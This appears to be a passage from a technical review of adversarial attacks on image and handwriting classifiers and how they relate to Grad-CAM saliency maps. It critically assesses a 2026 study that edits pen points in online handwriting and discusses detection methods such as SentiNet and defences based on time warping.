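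Where perturbations fall also depends on whether the attack is targeted. *SAIF* (2022) finds that perturbations from targeted attacks overlap less with boxes that people drew around the objects than those from untargeted attacks. The paper's explanation is that an untargeted attack only has to weaken features of the correct class, while a targeted attack also has to introduce features of another class, which can go elsewhere.

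Xu and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 by removing the perturbation from one region at a time and measuring how much the correct class's score recovered and how much the target's score fell. In an attack that changed an image's label from "badger" to "computer", perturbing most regions had mainly raised the score for "computer". They also confined an attack that changed "flatworm" to "knot" to the region that supported "flatworm", and the largest change in any region then had to grow from 0.25 to 1.2. This is only one image, but it shows how a correct map of the original class can be a poor guide to where a targeted attack works best. The radar attacks were all targeted, while frame importance concerned the correct class.

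More recent work still uses overlap scores, though not always with Grad-CAM. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) computes the interpretability score with an adversarial saliency map, which measures how changes to individual pixels affect the classification. The paper treats a higher score as a sign of a more explainable attack. But this map is even closer than Grad-CAM to the attack's own calculation, so high overlap is less surprising. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses Grad-CAM maps of the target class only to illustrate where the evidence lies, and states that they neither measure the size of the attack's gradients nor establish causes.

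### Maps that stay and maps that move

Another way to compare attacks with maps is to compute the map again after the attack. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with the airliner photograph described earlier. The probability of "boxer", the dog's class, fell from 40% to almost zero, but the map for that class still highlighted the dog.

They took this as evidence of robustness, but we would also expect it from a map that concerns one class at a time. An attack can succeed by raising the score for "airliner" far above the rest, without much changing the feature maps that respond to fur and ears or their influence on the score for "boxer". The map correctly shows which places support "boxer", but explaining why the network chose "airliner" requires a different map.

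One option is the map for "airliner", and another is the map for a class's probability, using Cai's formula from the section on how the map works. Since "airliner" has nearly all the probability, that formula gives approximately the map for "boxer" minus the map for "airliner", times a very small number. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) makes the same general criticism of maps based on a single class score, namely that a perturbation can raise a wrong class's score and alter the model's behaviour in regions that the map doesn't show.

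In other studies the maps do move. Xiao and colleagues attack photographs by shifting pixels very slightly instead of changing their colours. They made a network classify a picture of a mountain bike as a "goldfish", a "Maltese dog" and a "tabby cat", although people could hardly see any difference between the pictures. The CAM map of the original covered the bicycle, but the maps of the altered pictures highlighted completely different areas, which varied with the target class.

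In this example, nearly 90% of the pixel shifts were on the bicycle, which the original map had highlighted. The new map moved away from the bicycle, so anyone using it to find the attack would have looked in the wrong place.

*STROKE* (2026) describes a similar shift when about 2% of a photograph's pixels are covered. Its Grad-CAM maps usually cover the main object before the attack and often highlight other regions afterwards. But the second map is for the new class the network predicts, and maps for "boxer" and "airliner" could differ even on an unaltered photograph. The shift may therefore come from the change of class, the perturbation, or both.

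To separate the two, researchers have to keep the class fixed. Xu and colleagues did this for the badger in 2019, computing CAM maps for "badger" and "computer" before and after the attack. They showed all four maps on a common scale, so normalisation could not hide changes in strength. After the attack, the region supporting "badger" was weaker and the region supporting "computer" was stronger.

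*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps for a network trained to resist attacks and to learn classes from few examples. As the perturbation grew from 0.05 to 0.15, accuracy fell, but the highlights on four pictures (a sail, a fishing reel, a dome and a piano) stayed roughly where they were. Four pictures are too few to establish a rule, but they are another reason not to assume that the network's decision is stable because its map is. For time series, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used other explanation methods and showed that an attacker can change the prediction while keeping the explanation close to a pattern chosen in advance.

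*DiffGradCAM* describes changing the network instead of the input, by training it to produce misleading maps. For a DenseNet with a 7 × 7 map, the training rewards maps that highlight 28 cells around the edge and none in the centre, where most objects are.

Attackers more commonly tamper with training to plant a backdoor, which makes the network predict a chosen class whenever the input contains a particular trigger. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, compared Grad-CAM maps for one signal with several triggers. A fixed pattern at the start of the signal failed to change the prediction, and its map looked much like the original's. A trigger generated specifically for the signal did change the prediction, and its map showed more altered regions. The researchers judged these differences by eye. They also trained a separate network for each kind of trigger,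 so some of the differences may come from the networks rather than the triggers.

### Using the map to find a patch

Overlap between a heat map and an adversarial perturbation is easiest to find when the perturbation is a visible patch, such as a printed sticker that makes a network classify an image as a toaster. The patch contains most of the evidence for the predicted class, so a map for that class should highlight it. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) bases a defence on this idea.

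SentiNet computes the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps the region above 15% of the maximum. This region may include harmless parts of the picture, such as the face next to a patch, so SentiNet also computes maps for two other plausible classes and subtracts the areas they share with the first map.

The software tests whether the remaining region is an attack by pasting it onto 100 clean images and counting how many the network now assigns to the suspicious class. A large region could cause mistakes just by covering parts of the image, so the software repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's content. An attack should change many predictions with its original content but few with noise.

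On ImageNet photographs with a digital patch covering about a quarter of the picture, SentiNet detected 98.5% of successful attacks and correctly accepted 95.3% of clean images. In video of a banana next to a printed patch, it detected the patch in 93.7% of frames. It did worse on road signs with a small yellow flower as a backdoor trigger, detecting 85.0%. Chou and colleagues think the road-sign network's coarser heat maps caused this, because the extracted regions probably included unrelated parts of the sign.

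These results are better evidence than an overlap score because the pasting test directly checks whether the region can change a prediction, and the map is used only to choose the region. But SentiNet computes its maps after the attack, so the results do not show that the map of an unattacked input predicts where an attack will fall.

Attackers can adapt to such a defence. *IAP* (2025), which describes an attack with nearly invisible patches, measures how often the highest point of the Grad-CAM map falls outside the patch. The more often this happens, the less a defender can learn from the peak. Chou and colleagues tried to lower the map's values inside a visible patch, but the patch then fooled the network less often. They also couldn't move the highlighted area to a distant part of the image by changing only the patch. When they allowed changes to the whole image, they could make an image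 without a patch produce a heat map that looked the same as the one for a real patch.

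## Editing the pen points that the map marks

SentiNet computes Grad-CAM maps after an attack in order to detect it. In their July 2026 study of online handwriting, Tamura and colleagues compute the map before the attack and use it to choose which pen points to edit. They present this as an attack, but it can also be read as an experiment on what recognisers rely on. If the map marks the points a network needs, editing those points should harm recognition more than editing others.

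### One round of editing

The method, Adversarial Iterative Temporal Editing, starts from a convolutional network's Grad-CAM map for the character's correct class, stretched so that every pen point has a salience. Each round deletes the point with the highest salience and inserts a new one halfway between the pair of adjacent points with the lowest average salience. The number of points stays the same, so the edited character fits any network that accepted the original.

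The software never deletes the first or last point, because doing so could badly distort the character, and it can't delete a point in the same round it inserted it. It stops as soon as the network predicts any wrong class, or after a maximum number of rounds. This maximum is not given in the study.

Tamura and colleagues leave out Grad-CAM's final ReLU so that the software can still distinguish strong from weak evidence against the class when searching for the lowest salience.

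Suppose someone writes a 7 with seven points, moving right along the top and then diagonally down.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Original point | (0, 6) | (2, 6) | (4, 6) | (6, 6) | (5, 4) | (4, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Edited point | (0, 6) | (2, 6) | (4, 6) | (5, 4) | (4, 2) | (3.5, 1) | (3, 0) |

The corner at step 4 has the highest salience, so the software deletes that point, (6, 6). Steps 6 and 7 have the lowest average salience, −0.4, so it inserts their midpoint, (3.5, 1). With the ReLU, steps 5, 6 and 7 would all have a salience of zero, so the last two intervals would tie for the lowest average.

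The edited 7 has lost the tip of its corner, because the line now runs straight from (4, 6) to (5, 4). The inserted point lies on the existing line, so it doesn't change the drawing. Both edits change the timing. The pen now gets past the corner in one step instead of two and covers the final stretch in two steps instead of one.

### How far accuracy fell

The Unipen test sets contain 1,300 digits, 1,235 capitals and 1,235 lower-case letters. The CASIA test set is much larger, with 224,559 Chinese characters.

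For each dataset, Tamura and colleagues computed the maps on one convolutional network, then tested the edited characters on three networks not used in the editing: a second convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that processes the sequence both forwards and backwards) and a Transformer. The table shows accuracy before and after editing, in per cent.

| Characters | Mapped network | Second convolutional network | LSTM | Transformer |
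|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unipen digits | 98.9 → 25.5 | 98.8 → 58.2 | 98.8 → 70.2 | 98.2 → 68.8 |
| Unipen capitals | 98.1 → 15.0 | 97.5 → 61.8 | 97.7 → 60.3 | 95.5 → 65.0 |
| Unipen lower case | 97.1 → 18.4 | 97.7 → 70.5 | 96.5 → 59.7 | 94.8 → 62.0 |
| CASIA Chinese characters | 95.0 → 29.2 | 94.8 → 52.5 | 96.5 → 53.6 | 96.3 → 47.9 |

The study also tested seven attacks that add a perturbation to the coordinates. Several of these reduced the mapped network's accuracy more than editing did. The Carlini-Wagner attack cut that network's accuracy on digits to 0.69%, but the Transformer still recognised 97.1% of the same altered digits. Against the three unseen networks, editing was the strongest attack in all but one case. The exception was the second convolutional network on lower-case letters, where an additive attack reduced accuracy to 68.9%.

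For the Chinese characters in CASIA, the study compares editing with an attack that smooths the gradient along the time axis, which it calls the strongest additive baseline. That is broadly true for the Unipen data, but on CASIA this attack was the weakest of the seven against every unseen network. The best additive attacks on CASIA reduced accuracy to 74.4% for the second convolutional network, 89.6% for the LSTM and 90.4% for the Transformer. Editing still reduces accuracy much further, especially for the last two.

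Tamura and colleagues suggest that the edits transfer better to another convolutional network than to other designs, since similar networks should share more of their decision boundaries. Their table supports this only for digits, where the second convolutional network lost 40.6 percentage points, the LSTM 28.6 and the Transformer 29.4. The convolutional network lost the least on lower-case letters (27.2 points against 36.8 and 32.8) and Chinese characters (42.3 against 42.9 and 48.4), and on capitals it came between the other two.

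The lack of a consistent family advantage better fits another of their ideas, that the map leads the edits to structure that many kinds of network use to tell characters apart. But the edits could also work without targeting such structure. After many rounds, the pen may seem to race through one part of the character and nearly stop in another, which is probably rare in the training data. Four networks trained on the same characters could all fail on such an input because it is unfamiliar, as can happen in a deletion test.

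### Salience against gradients

On the Unipen characters only, the researchers tested whether Grad-CAM matters by replacing it with a simpler guide. They scored each pen point's importance by the length of the loss gradient with respect to the point's two coordinates. They also drew every character as a 64 × 64 greyscale image and used the pixel distance between the original and edited drawings to measure how visible the change was.

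| Characters and guide | Pixel distance | Mapped network (%) | Second convolutional network (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient | 9.92 | 64.6 | 76.8 | 88.8 |
| Digits, salience | 14.3 | 25.5 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| Capitals, gradient | 9.81 | 50.1 | 64.8 | 72.8 |
| Capitals, salience | 11.7 | 15.0 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| Lower case, gradient | 9.46 | 53.9 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| Lower case, salience | 11.7 | 18.4 | 70.5 | 59.7 |

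The Grad-CAM edits did more damage every time, and Tamura and colleagues conclude that salience suits temporal editing better than gradients do. But the Grad-CAM edits also changed the drawings more every time. On digits, the pixel distance was 44% larger with Grad-CAM, so some of the extra damage may come from the larger change.

The capitals are the closest to a matched comparison, with a distance only 19% larger. The gap there is still 35 points on the mapped network, which seems too big for the 19% difference alone to explain. On the second convolutional network, the gap shrinks to 3 points. With 1,235 test characters, that is only about one and a half standard errors (treating the two results as independent), so it could easily be chance.

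The researchers say the Grad-CAM edits are more visible because they tend to fall next to each other, while the gradient edits are spread over the character. This clustering is expected with a map stretched from a few cells, because the neighbours of the most salient point are usually nearly as salient.

Clustered deletions distort a curve much more than scattered ones. If a 0 is drawn as 50 evenly spaced points on a circle that fills the 64-pixel image, deleting one point moves the line inwards by about a quarter of a pixel. Five deletions far apart leave five such dents, all practically invisible. Deleting five points in a row replaces an arc with a straight line up to 2.2 pixels inside the original.

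So Grad-CAM might do better because its map is smooth, whether or not the map is right about where the evidence lies. One of the additive attacks, which smooths the gradient over seven neighbouring points, gives this idea some support. It lowered the LSTM's accuracy on digits to 80.6%, while the same attack without smoothing only lowered it to 93.2%. On the Chinese characters, however, smoothing made the attack weaker, so it doesn't always improve transfer. Smoothing the gradient guide before choosing the edits would test the idea directly.

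The gradient guide is also a weak opponent. The length of a gradient shows how sensitive the loss is to moving one point while all the others stay put, but an edit moves several points, each in a particular direction. A better estimate of what an edit does to the class score would be

Δy ≈ Σₛ gₛ · (x′ₛ − xₛ)

where gₛ is the gradient of the class score at step s, xₛ is the original point and x′ₛ is the point that occupies that step after the edit. In the example of the 7, the sum has three terms, because steps 4, 5 and 6 all change. The gradient at step 4 alone leaves out two of them, and its length doesn't show whether the move raises or lowers the score.

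For a character this short, one could test every possible edit instead of relying on an estimate. With 50 points, there are 48 possible deletions and 49 possible insertions, or about 2,350 combinations. Running the network on all of them would show where the map's choice ranks.

### The missing random control

Tamura and colleagues do not report what happens when the software picks the edits at random, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy from 98.9% to 25.5% is due to the map. The same kind of edit guided by gradients left accuracy at 64.6%, which shows that the choice of points matters but not that either guide beats random selection.

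If the network still recognised 90% of the digits after random edits, the map would clearly be marking points the network relies on. If random edits cut accuracy to 30%, the result would mainly show that the network can't cope with altered timing, and it would hardly matter which points the map marked.

Choosing points at random would scatter the edits, though, and they would do less damage for that reason alone. The map of a different input would be a fairer control, as in the deletion tests on images, because the edits would still cluster. If edits guided by the character's own map still did much more damage at the same pixel distance, that would be good evidence that the map is faithful.

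The limit on the number of rounds also matters, because a poor guide might reach the same result as a good one with more edits. Plotting accuracy after each round for each guide would show this difference, which a single accuracy figure can't.

### Does a character ever depend on one time step?

Some characters changed class after a single round, though the edited versions look almost identical to the originals. According to the study, correct classification of these characters relies on a single time step.

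A deletion and an insertion also shift every point between them by one position, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In the example of the 7, (5, 4) and (4, 2) are still part of the character but arrive one step early. If the software deletes point 10 of a 50-point character and inserts a midpoint between points 40 and 41, then 30 original points arrive one step early. The network receives different coordinates at 31 of its 50 time steps, although only one original point is gone.

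A shift of one step can change a convolutional network's output. Max pooling by two might compare steps 19 and 20, then steps 21 and 22. After the shift, it compares what used to be steps 20 and 21, then 22 and 23, and the largest value in each pair may change. Fully connected layers after the convolutions can also respond to the new positions.

Moving the point to the midpoint of its neighbours, instead of deleting it, would separate the two effects. This flattens the line in the same place but leaves every other point at its own time step. If the class still changed, that would mean the network depends on that point; if it didn't, the shift or the inserted point would be the more likely cause of the original change.

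The one-round cases are still the most interesting result in the study. The drawings hardly changed, so these cases show that a recogniser's output can depend on the order and spacing of the points even when a person would see the same character. After many rounds, the shape has changed as well, and it is harder to tell whether timing or shape caused the error.

### What averaging does to these maps

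The Unipen and CASIA maps come from networks with different final layers, which affects how far the maps can be trusted. The Unipen network has three convolutional blocks followed by a fully connected hidden layer of 512 units and a fully connected output layer, so averaging the gradients can make the map misleading. The map could mark a sharp bend near the end of a digit for deletion even if the network uses bends only near the start.

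The CASIA network uses global average pooling, with a mask that excludes the padding of shorter characters. Grad-CAM therefore loses no information by averaging the gradients at the last feature maps before the pooling, and in this respect the CASIA result is the cleaner test of the map.

Global pooling also weakens the objection about shifted points. When a stretch of the character moves by one step, its responses move along the feature maps, but their average should stay nearly the same. The mapped network's fall from 95.0% to 29.2% is therefore more likely to come from the edited places themselves. (Pooling earlier in a network can still make it react to a shift, and so can the unseen networks.)

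The comparison between salience and gradients covers only Unipen, where the map is less reliable, so it would be worth repeating on CASIA. It would also be worth using HiResCAM, which skips Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, to guide the edits on Unipen. If the edits then became more damaging without changing the drawing more, that would show that the averaging had put some of the earlier edits in the wrong places.

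For the Chinese characters, preprocessing joins all the strokes into one sequence, and the editing rules protect only the first and last points of that sequence. The software can therefore delete the end of a stroke in the middle of a character, or insert a point halfway across a pen lift, where the pen never touched the surface. The results may not carry over to a recogniser that receives the strokes separately, because it might detect such edits or never receive the inserted points.

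### Which digits resist

The digits 1 and 5 were the hardest to attack by editing, and 6, 8 and 9 were the easiest. Tamura and colleagues suggest that this is because 1 and 5 are single-stroke shapes, which are hard to move to another class without distorting the drawing. This explanation works for 1, since deleting a point from the middle of a straight line changes only the timing. It is less convincing for 5, which many people write with two strokes, while 6, 8 and 9 usually take one. Curvature may partly explain the difference, since deletions flatten curves, but 5 has a large curve too.

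They also suggest that complexity explains why editing worked better on letters than on digits. This difference appeared with the mapped network, the LSTM and the Transformer, but the second convolutional network did better on both sets of letters (61.8% and 70.5%) than on digits (58.2%).

Editing the marked pen points tended to make the network misread 2 as 4, while two of the additive attacks tended to make it misread 2 as 7. The researchers interpret this to mean that a 2 is closer to a 4 in timing and closer to a 7 in shape. The two kinds of attack did not differ for every digit, since both tended to turn 0 into 8 and 8 into 5.

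Kataoka, Kimura and Uchida (2023), in *Toward Defensive Letter Design*, offer a better way to measure resistance, although they worked with images of printed capitals. They applied small sign steps one at a time and counted how many each letter withstood before a convolutional network misread it. Most letters had a median of around 15 to 25 steps, and E had the lowest. A letter's resistance was not clearly related to how accurately the network read it before the attack. The mistakes were also highly asymmetric, with 383 images of B misread as E but only 10 images of E misread as B.

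A similar measure for pen data would be the number of rounds of editing before the model misclassifies each digit. Unlike a table of final mistakes, this count would distinguish a digit misclassified after one round from one misclassified after thirty.

### Earlier attacks and time warping

Few papers study attacks on online handwriting. Lopresti and Raim showed in 2005 that generated handwriting can be used to attack a system that identifies people by how they write. Most later attacks on pen data add perturbations using methods from image research. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) applied the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version to signals, with a plan to cover all 85 datasets in a standard archive.

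*Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020) tested white-box and black-box attacks on pen data. Against a fully convolutional network, the white-box attack produced 850 successful examples on a set of pen-written digits, and the black-box attack produced 129. On CharacterTrajectories, a set of letters, the counts were 706 and 9. The gap resembles the weak transfer of the additive attacks in 2026, although the black-box attack on the letters also made far smaller changes.

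*The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) describes CharacterTrajectories as a dataset of 2,858 characters, each recorded as the pen's velocity and force instead of its position. The dataset's creators also shifted the characters in time to align their velocity profiles as closely as possible. Training on aligned characters does little to teach a network to tolerate shifts, so edits might work especially well on this dataset.

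Editing and additive attacks are hard to compare fairly because the size of a change depends on whether it is judged by the drawing or by the coordinates. In the Unipen experiments, the coordinates run from −1 to 1, and all the additive attacks except Carlini-Wagner could change each coordinate by at most 0.1. If the line of a character is 5 units long, neighbouring points are about 0.1 apart, so a single edit moves each shifted point by about that much. After ten rounds in the same two regions, the points between them arrive ten steps early, and the position at each of those time steps may be up to a whole unit from the original. The drawing may look cleaner than one with jitter, but the coordinates that the network receives have changed by far more than the 0.1 limit on the additive attacks.

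Dynamic time warping gives a distance that is closer to how a person would judge such a change. It may match a point in one sequence to an earlier or later point in the other, as long as the order is kept, and it uses the matching with the lowest total:

DTW(X, Z) = min over P of Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ d(Xᵢ, Zⱼ)

Here P is a list of matched pairs (i, j) that runs from the start of both sequences to the end, and d is the distance between two points. For the 7, comparing the points step by step gives 2.24 + 2.24 + 1.12 = 5.59 (summed before rounding). Time warping matches (5, 4) and (4, 2) with themselves, so only the lost corner and the inserted point add to the total, which is 3.12. The difference grows in a longer character, because each shifted point adds to the step-by-step total but not to the time-warping total.

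Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, built an attack using the dynamic time warping distance. They proved that, for the same limit, this distance permits every adversarial example that the ordinary squared distance permits, and others. It includes all of the squared distance's examples because matching the points step by step is one of the allowed matchings. Their attack follows gradients to adjust a signal's values, while editing changes which points are in the sequence. Both can reach inputs that a limit on each coordinate would exclude, which may be one reason editing does so well.

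Defences have mostly targeted additive attacks. In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, Han (2025) trained networks on signals with added noise, missing values or smoothing, and averaged the predictions of six of them. Against one iterative attack, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 55.9%. None of these alterations changes the timing, and smoothing seems better suited to removing jitter than to undoing an edit.

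Time warping is a more obvious candidate. Yamashita and Iwana (2024) proposed it as a defence for time-series networks in *Improving the Robustness of Time Series Neural Networks from Adversarial Attacks*. They had earlier used transformations of the input to defend online handwriting recognisers against additive attacks. Editing is a crude form of time warping, since it speeds the pen up in one place and slows it down in another. A network that tolerates random changes of speed should therefore be harder to fool, if the edits work mainly by changing the timing.

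Respacing the points evenly along the line before recognition would be an even simpler defence. It would undo the effect of every inserted midpoint and most of the shifts, leaving only the flattened curves. If accuracy on the edited digits then returned to nearly 98.9%, the errors would have come mainly from changes in timing. If it stayed low, deleting points would have removed shape information that the network needed. Tamura and colleagues leave defences against editing to future work.
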